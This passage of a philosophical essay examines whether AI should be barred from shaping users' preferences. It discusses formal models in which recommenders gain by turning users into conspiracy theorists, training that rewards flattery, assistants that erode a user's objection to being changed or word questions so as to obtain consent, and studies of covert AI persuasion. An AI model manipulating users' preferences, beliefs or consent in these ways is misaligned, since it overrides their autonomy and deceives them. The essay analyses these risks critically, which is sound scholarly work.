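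So the answer depends on how much weight Ines's present and later preferences each get. An error theorist would want to use Ines's own weights, but would have to ask either the present Ines or the later one, and each might well give most of the weight to her own preferences.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of this problem. In the usual mathematical description of an AI's task, a fixed reward function scores each step according to the situation, the AI's action and the situation that results, and the AI tries to maximise the total. Carroll and colleagues instead give each "cognitive state" θ, which includes a person's preferences, beliefs and moods, its own reward function. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world, so we have to choose which θ's reward function to use for each step before we can say which behaviour is best.

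In the simplest case, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone at each step. At first he has no interest in them, and he scores being shown one at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once he has seen one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores being shown more at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI stops showing them to him, his original preferences return.

Suppose we score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Over n steps, an AI that always shows him conspiracy theories scores −100 once and +100 on each of the other n − 1 steps, for a total of 100n − 200. An AI that always leaves him alone scores 10n. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but showing him conspiracy theories scores higher over three (100 to 30), and its lead grows by 90 with each additional step.

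The calculation leaves out any preference Bob has against being changed. Let c be a one-time penalty for violating it. Influence still pays if

100n − 200 − c > 10n, or n > (200 + c)/90

(If leaving Bob alone scored nothing, the threshold would be 2 + c/100.) With a penalty of 1,000, the AI needs 14 steps. With a penalty of 30,000, which is 300 times Bob's dislike of the first conspiracy theory, it needs 336 steps, or less than a year of daily use.

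A penalty that recurred at every step would work much better. At 90 points a step, the AI would never gain by influencing Bob, however long the influence went on. But Bob objects only until the AI changes him. From the second step on, he is a conspiracy theorist who likes what he sees, so a method that grades each step by his preferences at that step counts his objection only at the first. To keep penalizing the AI, the method would have to count Bob's earlier objection after he has dropped it, and a defense of premise 4 has to show why that objection still counts.

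Carroll and colleagues consider a different fix, in which the original Bob strengthens his objection in proportion to the length of the period. But if he may do that, the conspiracy theorist may too, and each can keep escalating to outweigh the other indefinitely.

Bob's numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. For changes that cannot be undone, Carroll and colleagues prove that if someone's average satisfaction per step would be higher after the change than the best she could have had without it, influencing her becomes the best policy once the period is long enough. This is because a one-time loss of any size becomes negligible in a long enough average. Making the AI plan only a step or two ahead would protect Bob, but it doesn't solve the problem in general, because clickbait brings an immediate reward and does its damage later, when users lose trust in what they see. YouTube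 explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

### Rules for choosing whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues use the term "real-time reward" for grading each step by the preferences of the moment. They think recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to it, since each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. They compare this rule with seven others and test them on several invented people besides Bob.

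One of these is Derek, adapted from an example of Parfit's. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he doesn't pursue it. An AI could motivate him to, but he would then dislike the life of a poet and score it at −10 a step. The table gives the best policy for Bob and for Derek under the four rules in which one self grades each step, and under a fifth in which every self is considered.

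| Rule | Whose preferences grade each step | Bob, who starts with no interest in conspiracy theories | Derek, who starts with the ambition to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Those the person starts with | Leave him alone | Make him a poet and keep him one |
| Real-time | Those he has at that step | Make him a conspiracy theorist | Leave him alone |
| Final | Those he ends up with | Make him a conspiracy theorist | Make him a poet, then stop at the last step |
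| Natural | Those he would have had at that step without the AI | Leave him alone | Make him a poet and keep him one |
| Every self | All those the AI could give him, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The initial rule seems to fit naturally with premise 4, and it protects Bob if he isn't yet a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns his preferences. But if he already is one, under this rule the AI would keep him one and draw him back in if he lost interest by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, applying to one person a term that writers on advanced AI have mostly used for the values of whole societies. Measuring Bob's preferences again every month wouldn't help, because he would report the same preferences each time.

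Carroll and colleagues also describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who comes to enjoy whatever job she does. At first she likes only delivering finished soups. Under the initial rule, the robot has a reason to stop her from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when adding one would improve the score, because after one onion she would like both jobs equally and deliver fewer soups. Under the real-time rule, the robot should instead block the plates until she gives up and learns to like onions, because each soup needs three onions and a player who enjoys handling them has more to enjoy.

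The initial rule doesn't even reliably prevent shaping. It has the AI turn Derek into someone who hates his life, because Derek originally wanted to be a poet. Charlie, another of the invented people, wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one short of his target. The AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he first wished, which scores 0 by his original preferences but −5 by his new ones, because he is anxious and still missing his target.

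The real-time rule spares Derek, and it is appealing because it judges each moment by the preferences the person has at the time. But it can recommend a change that the person opposes both before and after it happens. Suppose a person initially scores each step 5 if the AI leaves her alone and 0 if it influences her, but once influenced, she would give scores of 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. Both selves would rather be left alone. Yet over ten steps, leaving her alone scores 50 and influencing her every time scores 180. The rule favors influence only because it makes her give higher scores. Since her later self objects too, this is a good reason to doubt that the rule respects later preferences at all.

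The final rule is worse for Bob than the real-time rule. Influencing him raises the total from the first step, because his initial dislike is never counted. With Derek, the AI keeps him writing until the last moment and then stops, so that he judges the whole period when he longs to be a poet, not as he felt while living as one. Carroll and colleagues liken this rule to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. An answer may already have influenced the person judging it by then, so this kind of training gives the system an incentive to flatter.

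The natural rule avoids freezing people, since it lets their preferences develop as they would have without the AI. It still makes Derek a poet, because without the AI he would have gone on wanting to be one. It also ignores any improvement the AI might make to what someone wants, and it requires an account of what would have happened without the AI. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a forum post that considers the same remedy, says it is not clear how to define such counterfactual preferences. A recommender cannot do nothing, because it has to show its users something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as the equivalent of doing nothing, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

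Carroll and colleagues also write a ban directly into the model. Their rule maximises real-time satisfaction, but only among policies that leave the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the AI. This is like setting Kanwal and Tran's budget for influence to zero, but stricter, because it compares the whole range of ways a person's preferences might develop and not just the average. Since the AI doesn't change the person's preferences, there is no need to choose between an earlier self and a later one that the AI has created. However, in most of the examples the rule forbids the AI from doing anything.

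The rule that consults every self comes from Carroll and colleagues too. An AI may adopt a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total as θ would score it, and a θ is reachable if the AI could bring it about. Among the policies that pass, it must choose one that no other passing policy improves on for some selves without making any worse off. This permits shaping that all the selves welcome, as a good tutor's might be. It fails in the opposite direction from the real-time rule, because it gives a veto to people who don't exist. Suppose the assistant could turn Ines into a supporter of the factory. That possible Ines would be worse off if the assistant restored the river, so the assistant may not restore it, although the real Ines has asked it to and nobody intends to change her. The more persuasive an AI becomes, the more selves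 it can reach and the more vetoes it must respect. If nothing passes the test except doing nothing, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether the system should be built at all.

### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a better formula would get all these cases right, because of the example of Diana, whose AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised and has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even on days when she is tired and won't like it.

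Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's. Being nudged scores −100 before the change and +100 after it, and being left alone scores +10 before and −100 after. Every rule in the table therefore gives the same answer for both of them. Yet many people who would want the AI to leave Bob alone would want it to get Diana off the couch. If both reactions are right, no rule based only on the numbers can give the right answer for both people.

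Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on what the scores leave out, but they doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant from people and score it. They also name one omission that matters a great deal for the argument for a ban. Their reward functions score what the AI does and cannot score the change from one set of preferences to another. Bob can score a conspiracy theory at −100, but he cannot add that he objects to becoming a conspiracy theorist, or that he would accept becoming one if shown good evidence. Second-order preferences can enter the model only indirectly, through scores for actions. The rules that fail in the table are therefore rules about first-order preferences, and the argument for a ban can also appeal to second-order ones.

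The missing scores could be added by letting each self score the change from one θ to another. Bob's original self might score his conversion at −1,000, while Diana's tired self might not mind hers, which would distinguish the two cases. But the conspiracy theorist might score his own conversion at +1,000 because he thinks it showed him the truth, and someone would still have to decide which of the two scores counts.

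### Acting on what one wants now

The best reply on behalf of the ban is that nobody has to say this, because people can only decide by what they want at the time. If Ines votes today on a law against preference shaping, or chooses her assistant's settings, she will go by what she wants today. She doesn't need to prove that her present preferences outrank the ones that houseplants would give her. Nor did the young Russian need a theory of earlier and later selves to sign his document. He wanted the peasants to have the land, and signing made that more likely.

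Deciding by present preferences suits an error theorist because it uses only the instrumental "should" that she has kept. A realistic agent also decides this way, by its present goals. This approach replaces premise 4, which seemed to give earlier preferences a special authority, with the observation that the people now deciding what AI may do already have certain preferences.

By the preferences Ines holds today, the houseplants lose 10 to 40, so she would refuse even if she had no objection to being changed as such. Her dislike of interference no longer has to outweigh a gain of fifty points.

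Ines also doesn't have to commit permanently to her current preferences. They may include a process preference about how her later preferences arise. She might want the assistant to follow her later preferences if she changes her mind after years of thought or an argument with friends, but not if the assistant steered her. Her later preferences would then count because her current ones allow it. Process preferences can also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, if Diana asked for a trainer who would ignore her complaints and Bob never asked for anything similar.

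However, the reply protects people only as far as their present wants oppose shaping, and Derek's favor it. If he acts on what he wants now and doesn't object to being pushed, he will tell the AI to make him a poet and to ignore him when he complains. In a case like his, justifying the ban again requires a second-order preference strong enough to outweigh what shaping would achieve.

It also gives the later self the same permission. Once Ines has become a houseplant lover, she too can act on what she wants, and she may vote to repeal the law or change the assistant's settings. Those who passed the law cannot tell her that her approval counts for less than her earlier objection did, only that they decided first. A ban defended in this way can prevent people from being changed into selves who approve of the change, but it offers no remedy once they have been. If an AI broke the ban and changed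 Ines, the ban would also forbid a second AI from changing her back without her consent, because that would be shaping her preferences against the wishes she then had.

For that reason, it matters a great deal when "now" is. The reply assumes that the people deciding have not yet been shaped, but many of them have used recommender systems for years. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, he can give the same reply. He wants more conspiracy theories, and if the system that supplied them also led him to distrust anyone who might change his mind, he also objects to being changed.

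## What if an AI changes the preference against being changed?

Bob's objection to having his mind changed may come from the same system that gave him the conspiracy theories. An AI could also remove that kind of objection from someone who already has it. The argument for a ban relies on second-order preferences to restrain an AI, but the AI may be able to shape those preferences too. How well they restrain the AI depends on what they cover.

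### Removing the objection first

Suppose Ines's objection to being changed has a weight of 60. Leaving her preferences alone then scores 40 and shaping them scores 30, so her assistant holds back. But her objection covers only her first-order preferences, such as her concern for the river, and not the objection itself. The assistant therefore spends a month making her more relaxed about change, perhaps by showing her cheerful stories about people who reinvented themselves. Once the objection's weight is 0, shaping scores 90, and the assistant starts shaping her preferences toward houseplants. Neither step went against a preference Ines had when the assistant took it.

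The assistant might not need to raise the subject. In his Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt (2005) traces second-order desires to people's ability to observe themselves from a distance. Someone who does this may want to remain the sort of person she sees or to be different. An AI that influences what Ines notices about herself could move her from wanting to stay the same to wanting to be different.

This trick works best if she objects to being changed only for as long as she minds it. She then loses nothing by ceasing to mind, just as she loses nothing when her taste for jazz fades. But she may want not to be changed next year even if she would no longer mind by then. In that case the cheerful stories threaten something she wants now, and a rule that applied her present preferences to the assistant's whole plan would forbid the assistant from starting it. The plan would be allowed if the assistant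 only had to check, before each action, whether she objected to that action.

Ines could close the gap more directly by wanting none of her preferences changed, including this one. The cheerful stories would then go against her wishes from the first day. This preference isn't paradoxical, but if she later found her own rigidity tiresome, the assistant couldn't help her loosen up without violating the preference she wanted to lose. She might do better with a process preference that covers itself, which would let argument, but not hidden influence, change her mind about interference.

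Even if Ines's preference against being changed also applies to itself, the assistant can still change her beliefs about what is happening to her. If it convinces her that she has always loved plants and is only now finding out, she will think she is learning about her preferences. Russell calls this kind of learning preference update. She will therefore see no reason to object.

### Gandhi and the pills

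In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that will turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die. But suppose the pill only makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts.

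Now suppose that each pill removes one percentage point of Gandhi's original reluctance to murder, and that every version of Gandhi is comfortable with losing five points but no more. The original Gandhi takes five pills and means to stop. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95 percent of the original reluctance, and he is comfortable with going down to 90. After twenty rounds of five pills, Gandhi has $100 million and no reluctance left.

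This happens without anyone changing Gandhi's second-order preference. At every stage, he still wants not to become much more murderous than he is now. But "now" refers to a different Gandhi each time, so it wouldn't help if he also wanted to keep this preference.

Alexander's remedy is for the original Gandhi to commit to a fixed limit. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. When he reaches the limit of 95 percent, he will wish he could move it to 90. The limit is arbitrary, which should suit an error theorist, because Gandhi needs a limit he can keep to, not an objectively correct one.

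The influence limits that Kanwal and Tran propose work in a similar way, because they measure change from a baseline rather than from last month's preferences. Suppose Ines wants to campaign for 10 hours a week, and would keep wanting to without the assistant. She wouldn't mind a drop of half an hour, so the assistant reduces the time she wants to spend by half an hour each month. If she compares each month only with the one before, she will have stopped campaigning after twenty months without ever minding. If the limit were 3 hours from the baseline, the assistant would have to stop after six months.

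Ines is worse off than Gandhi in one respect. He sees every pill and knows what it does, so he can count to five. If her assistant changes her preferences by rearranging what she reads, she may not know there is anything to count. An oath would then be useless to her, and someone else would have to measure the gap.

### Instilling a view and the wish to keep it

An AI could also strengthen a person's objection to being changed. Suppose an AI gets Bob interested in conspiracy theories, then encourages him to take pride in his loyalty to them and to treat every challenge as an attack. Before the AI encouraged that loyalty, another AI could have talked him out of his interest without going against his wishes. Now he would object, so a ban would protect the interest the first AI gave him. If the ban had been in force from the start, it would have stopped the first AI from creating that interest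 only if Bob had objected then.

The AI reduced the weight of Ines's objection from 60 to 0, and it might raise the weight of Bob's from 0 to 60. If the AI can set the weight of an objection, that weight does little to limit what the AI does.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's stated views on housing, immigration and economic policy through personalised conversations. The conversations made people less confident in their views, with effects that lasted up to 21 days, but the AI showed no ability to make them more confident. If second-order preferences behave in the same way, it would be easier for an AI to remove Ines's objection than to strengthen Bob's. They may not, because being confident in a political belief is different from wanting to keep it.

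### Adding more levels

If an AI can remove a second-order preference because nothing protects it, perhaps a third-order preference could protect it. People do have third-order preferences. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Stuart Armstrong starts from a wish he thinks many people share, that their choice between two things should not depend on a third thing they don't choose. A well-known joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser shows why. He orders apple pie rather than blueberry, then switches to blueberry when the waitress says there is also cherry. Yet someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy also lets her choice depend on a slice she doesn't take. Armstrong thinks she can reasonably endorse her choice of cake over her general rule about choices, which is a third-order preference.

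But a third-order preference that protects only the second-order one is unprotected, so the AI can change it first. If Ines has four levels of preference and each protects only the level below, the assistant can remove the fourth, then the third, then the second, and then change what she wants. Each additional level adds only one step. Armstrong assumes for simplicity that people have nothing above the fourth level and that higher levels take precedence over lower ones, though he says it isn't clear how to weigh them. Precedence would make the problem worse, because an AI that controlled the highest level could use it to overrule the others.

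In 1975, Gary Watson found a similar weakness in Frankfurt's account of second-order volitions. He objected that someone might be a wanton about his second-order volitions, not caring which of them wins. "What gives these volitions any special relation to 'oneself'?" he asked (quoted in Peeters 2016, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*). If the answer is a third-order volition, one can ask the same about that, and so on without end.

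Marilyn Friedman and Irving Thalberg raised a related objection in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that the judgements a manipulated or oppressed person makes about herself may be "just as tainted" as her everyday decisions. This objection is closer to the problem with AI than Watson's, which would apply even to someone nobody had ever interfered with, because it gives a reason to distrust the higher level even if we had a good reason to stop at that level.

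### Engineered wholeheartedness

Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series with a decisive commitment to one of her desires. Watson thought this arbitrary, because it amounts to refusing to continue the series. In a later paper, Frankfurt conceded that his wording had been "terribly obscure" and compared the commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could always add it up again, but if her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one, she can stop without being arbitrary. A person can likewise stop evaluating her desires when she finds no conflict among them and expects none. Frankfurt called this wholehearted identification. In 1992 he described it as a kind of satisfaction, meaning that the person has no tendency or inclination to alter her condition.

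This answers Watson fairly well. Ines can be wholehearted about the river without having a fourth-order opinion about her third-order preferences, and few people would think her attachment to it arbitrary because she lacks one.

Frankfurt's satisfaction account doesn't help against an AI that engineers wholeheartedness. A calculator that someone has tampered with may give the same wrong total every time, so repeating the sum no longer helps to confirm the answer. Similarly, an assistant that succeeds in shaping Ines's preferences will leave her with no conflict and no inclination to change, because any remaining restlessness would lower her satisfaction. The more thoroughly it shapes her, the better she meets Frankfurt's condition. Taylor argues in *Identification and Quasi-Desires* that the satisfaction account fails because it rests on a person's attitudes towards her own desires. In Ines's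 case, the assistant has changed those attitudes.

A defender of Frankfurt can accept all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups his theory with others that treat the origin of a person's higher-order attitudes as irrelevant to whether she governs herself. On a strict version, the new Ines acts autonomously when she waters her plants, however she came to want them. It may even be right to treat her as autonomous now. But this version gives no grounds for objecting to the assistant that changed her, and it cannot justify a ban on shaping preferences because it cannot distinguish shaped preferences from unshaped ones.

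### Preferences that arose in the right way

Suppose Ines's neighbor Petra came to love houseplants after inheriting her aunt's. She and the new Ines now have the same tastes and are equally content with them. To tell them apart, we have to look at how each came to be this way.

John Christman and Alfred Mele proposed historical conditions of this kind in the 1990s. On their view, a person's endorsement of her desires counts only if certain distorting influences played no part in its history. The test in Christman's 1991 version is whether she resisted the way a desire developed, or would have resisted if she had paid attention to the process, provided that nothing was preventing her from reflecting. Petra passes this test because she watched herself become fond of her aunt's plants and didn't mind, but Ines fails it because she would have minded if she had seen what the assistant was doing.

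Nora Ammann applies a similar idea to AI in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. She argues that people's values are malleable, that some changes in them seem problematic and others don't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect them. She concludes that AI must neither cause illegitimate value change nor "forestall legitimate cases of value change". For her, legitimacy concerns the process of change, much as people ask whether a government came to power in the right way and not only whether its policies are good. The second requirement would forbid an AI to lock in Ines's present preferences, even if she had asked for that through a stability preference that also applied to itself.

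It is difficult to say which histories make a preference legitimate. The *Personal Autonomy* article notes that philosophers struggle to separate reasoning that makes a person autonomous from reasoning that undermines her autonomy without relying on the idea they want to explain. If a preference is legitimate when no manipulation produced it, and manipulation is influence that produces preferences illegitimately, the definitions are circular. The condition also cannot rule out all outside influence. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out, nobody creates her desires from nothing, so a theory that demanded this would imply that nobody is autonomous.

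An error theorist can use process preferences to escape the circularity. The right way for Ines's preferences to change is whichever way she accepts, and Petra may accept a different way. Franklin and colleagues treat calm, informed reflection similarly. They regard the demand for it as itself a meta-preference, so it has authority over people who want to be judged that way.

Process preferences also have histories, so one could require that a person's process preferences approve of how they arose. Suppose Ines accepts changes that come from argument and experience but not from hidden influence, and she came to this view by arguing with friends. Her process preference then approves of its own history. If her assistant had secretly given her the same preference, it would fail the test. Now suppose the assistant secretly gives her a different preference, which accepts anything the assistant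 does to her preferences. This one also approves of its own history, so a manipulator can pass the test by instilling a preference that permits the manipulation.

If an AI has already shaped someone's process preferences, therefore, "the right way" has to come from outside her present preferences. It could still come from the process preferences Ines had before she acquired the assistant, or from people whom no AI had shaped, who could agree on a rule that covered her. Either choice needs a reason for relying on those preferences in particular, and a theorist who said that argument is simply a better source of preferences than hidden influence would be appealing to objective value.

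Armstrong suggests that an AI might determine people's preferences from data it can't influence, such as their behaviour over the past year. The AI would try to work out what a person wanted in the past, not what she wants now, so it would gain nothing by changing her today. This could protect Ines's concern for the river, since a year of campaigning leaves plenty of evidence. It would do less to protect her process preference, which she may never have acted on.

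### Asking people what they want to want

When a preference doesn't show in behaviour, the obvious way to learn about it is to ask, but the question can create the preference. This is a problem in a survey, and it is worse when an AI asks the question, because the AI can then shape the preference that is supposed to restrain it. Armstrong warns that an AI "can influence the endorsed meta-preference by the choice of questions".

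Suppose Ines has no view on whether an AI should change her preferences. If her assistant asked, "Would you mind if I quietly changed what you enjoy?", she would probably say she would mind. If it instead asked, "Would you like me to help you discover new things to enjoy?", she would probably say yes, and the assistant would record her consent. Both answers could be sincere, and either might become a lasting second-order preference, but the assistant would have chosen which one she formed by choosing which question to ask.

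Either question would itself shape her preferences if it gave her a lasting new one. A ban on all shaping would then forbid the assistant to ask whether she wants to be shaped, and without asking it might never find out. Somebody with no stake in the answer could instead ask her before she first uses the assistant, wording the question in several ways to see whether her answer stays the same. The assistant would then not choose the wording, but if she had no view beforehand, asking her couldn't reveal one.

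### How far AI now shifts opinions

Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI can change someone's second-order preferences, but two large studies from 2026 measured its effect on opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted participants' ratings, compared with a conversation about something else, and how much further AI shifted them.

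| Human persuaders | Shift produced | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. They had chosen the issues and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. In a fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

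When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. AI's effect on giving had disappeared when people faced a new decision about four and a half months later.

All these people had agreed to a conversation in which someone would argue with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a chatbot that argued covertly. Over eight weeks of ordinary use, it brought up universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. According to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a monthly payment of $1,500 shifted by 1 percentage point with the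 covert chatbot, a change too small to distinguish from zero, and by 21 points with the open conversation.

One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. But users who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded than the others, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. This is some evidence against the slow, unnoticed change that threatens Ines's campaigning, at least when the AI only adds a few sentences to its replies. The researchers had restrained the chatbot, and they changed only its instructions, not its training. When they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot similarly instructed to praise it, opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of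 that shift remained three weeks later.

An opinion about basic income is not a second-order preference, since someone can come to favor the payments and still not want an AI to change her views. Second-order preferences might be easier to change, because few people have thought about them, or harder, because they come up in conversation even less often than basic income does. Researchers could easily test this by repeating these experiments with the claim that it is fine for an AI to change people's tastes without telling them, and measuring how much people mind such changes before and after.

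Temporarily weakening a person's preference against being changed could be enough to let an AI change their other preferences. If Ines stopped minding change for a few months, her assistant could replace her concern for the river with a love of houseplants during that time. Her dislike of being changed might then return, but it would now make her resist losing her love of houseplants.

Open persuasion also creates a problem for the process preference. Ines accepts changes that come from argument, so her assistant may openly argue that hidden influence is harmless. If it convinces her, it may then use hidden influence without having violated her process preference at any step. She could try to prevent this by excluding that subject from argument, but she would also shut out any good reasons to change her mind about it.

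Ines could instead be stricter about what counts as argument. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded people largely by making many factual claims, about 37 per conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when the AI was making things up. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Ines might accept argument from an assistant that kept to that pace, although it would still be as persuasive as the best human persuaders in the study.

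## What protects people who have no such preference?

Ines has second-order preferences that an AI could violate. Judging by the surveys of what people want, many others have no such preferences, so premise 2 is false of them. Some adults don't care whether anyone changes what they want, and others would welcome it. Many people object to changes in some of their preferences but not in others. Very young children have no view yet, and people who haven't been born have no preferences at all. An error theorist who wants to protect all of them needs more than one argument.

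### Adults who don't mind

Suppose Ines's fellow campaigner Tomas wants the river clean as much as she does, but doesn't care what he will want next year. He may still want his concern for the river to outweigh his laziness tonight, so he isn't necessarily a wanton in Frankfurt's sense. Some people may lack even that kind of preference. Pomona College's notes on Frankfurt's paper list young children and some adults among the wantons.

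The goal-based reason still protects part of what Tomas wants. His campaigning helps the river as much as Ines's does, so losing his concern for it would be bad by his present standards, even though he doesn't mind the loss itself. An error theorist can point this out to him. Franklin and colleagues think there is strong reason to want one's preferences to change only by means that are not manipulative, help with one's goals and are meant to serve one's best interests. Tomas could adopt this preference for the sake of the river.

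However, his reason protects the river rather than Tomas himself. Suppose his assistant offers to work on the river permanently, with a 60 percent chance of success, if he lets it make him love houseplants instead. He should accept by his present goals, since his own campaigning has only a 30 percent chance. Ines could make the same calculation, but her stability preference would count against the deal. The goal-based reason also doesn't protect tastes. If a person wants only things that are matters of taste and doesn't mind being changed, neither internal ground protects her from an AI that replaces her tastes with others she will enjoy as much.

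### Adults who mind about some things

Ines's father let the assistant broaden his taste in music, but suppose he wants it to leave his religious faith alone. His preferences support a ban on shaping his faith and give no reason against shaping his taste. But changing his taste might also weaken his faith, for example if the new music brings him friends who find churchgoing ridiculous. Brooks describes a similar side effect in people who set out to become more empathetic. To respect the father's preference, the assistant would have to predict such side effects and avoid music likely to cause them.

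It would also have to know which matters he minds about. Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommenders tell users what they have inferred about them. If a system has concluded that someone loves 1970s musicals, she could say whether that fits preferences she recognises as her own. If it doesn't, the system could treat what she watched as an anomaly. They also think preferences about preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. Passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. A list of protected matters might therefore stay accurate for years, but it can't include matters the person has never thought about, and on those Ines's father is in the same position as Tomas.

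### Adults who want to be changed

When someone wants an AI to change her preferences, her second-order preference counts in favour of shaping, and a universal ban would frustrate it. Ashton and Franklin say that manipulation, unlike self-development, happens without the target's permission, and they don't think manipulation has to be hidden. If people object to shaping because it happens without their permission, their preferences support a rule that an AI may shape a person's preferences only with her consent.

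The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the abolition of man*, argues that people who reject objective morality can keep norms of this kind. He thinks it matters whether people actively consent to an interaction that might change their values, understand what it involves, and are free to stay out of it. He is happy for others to try to win him over with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his brain directly, as engineers adjust a neural network in training. In a note he suggests that this difference may depend on what he consents to and which changes he expects to endorse, which would make it an internal reason.

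Suppose Vera asks her assistant to remove her craving for whisky. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, writes that it would generally be impermissible to hypnotise someone without his consent to remove his desire for whisky, but he sees nothing wrong with putting someone off whisky by explaining the evidence that links heavy drinking to cancer. Even hypnosis seems acceptable in Vera's case, because she has consented, knows what she is asking for and can stop it halfway. Her taste for whisky is conditional, so by her present standards she loses nothing when it goes. A universal ban would leave her with the craving even though she doesn't object to losing it.

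Hugo asks for a larger change. He wants the assistant to make him content with anything, so that his preferences would score 100 out of 100 whatever happened. If consent requires only a sincere yes, the assistant may do it. But Hugo also wants his daughter to be safe, even if he stops caring about it. After the change he would be content even if she came to harm, and he would do less to prevent it. If he hasn't thought of this, he doesn't understand what he is agreeing to. His present wishes give him a reason to ask for something narrower, such as help minding his own bad luck less.

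Hugo's consent would also be the last that meant anything, because he would then be content with every further change the assistant asked him to permit and would never want to refuse. But Vera can still refuse the next proposal after she has lost her craving.

Hugo's state of mind when he asks matters too. In *Childhood and Personhood*, Schapiro imagines a friend who decides during a severe depression to quit a job she otherwise enjoys. Schapiro argues that nobody may trick the friend out of quitting merely because it is a bad choice, and that doing so would be justified only if the depression meant the choice wasn't really hers. If Hugo were depressed, the assistant could wait for him to recover and ask him again.

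But suppose Hugo is well, has no children, cares only about how his life feels, and repeats the request after thinking about it for a year. His own preferences then give the assistant no reason to refuse. If other people find the life he wants empty, an error theorist would see that as only a preference they have about him.

### Young children

Carlsmith's essay replies to C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis claimed that people who shape others' values without believing in an objective morality treat those people as a poultry-keeper treats young birds, shaping them for purposes the birds know nothing about. One way to avoid this would be to influence people only in ways they would endorse from their own point of view. Carlsmith objects that very young children don't yet have a settled point of view.

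Carlsmith imagines parents who wonder whether to teach their child to share. If the child is at heart a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness, she would, on reflection, despise the lesson, and her parents would be bending her will to theirs. But there may be no fact about what she is at heart. He describes a child as "somewhere in between a lump of clay and a fully-formed agent". Her parents can't just ask her what sort of person she wants to be, because they are helping to create the person who would answer.

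Children do have first-order preferences. Schapiro points out that a two-year-old can make it clear that she doesn't want to go to bed, or that she prefers sandals to gym shoes. Carlsmith warns against treating such wants as the seeds of a child's real values. He thinks that if someone turned a baby into a superintelligence, the result might be a grotesque extension of its desire to play and its need for its mother. But he is uneasy about this argument, because a machine that loved only paperclips could call him a child too and raise him to love paperclips. He hopes there is a middle ground but doesn't say where it lies.

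Schapiro argues that adults may overrule children because children's choices are not yet fully their own. Bad judgement alone wouldn't justify this, because adults have no right to overrule other adults who choose badly. An infant has no will to oppose, so in her view there is no meaningful difference between imposing help on it and offering help. A rule of consent depends on that difference, so it can't apply to infants.

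People also dispute where childhood ends. Schapiro says in an article that an adult can speak "in her own voice". *What Is a Child*, a blog post from PLATO, an organisation that promotes philosophy for young people, objects that some people under 17 can do this and some over 21 cannot. Carlsmith thinks adults are still partly malleable too, since they shape one another's values whenever they argue, make friends or fall in love. If he is right, even a thoughtful adult may have no settled view on some questions for an AI to consult.

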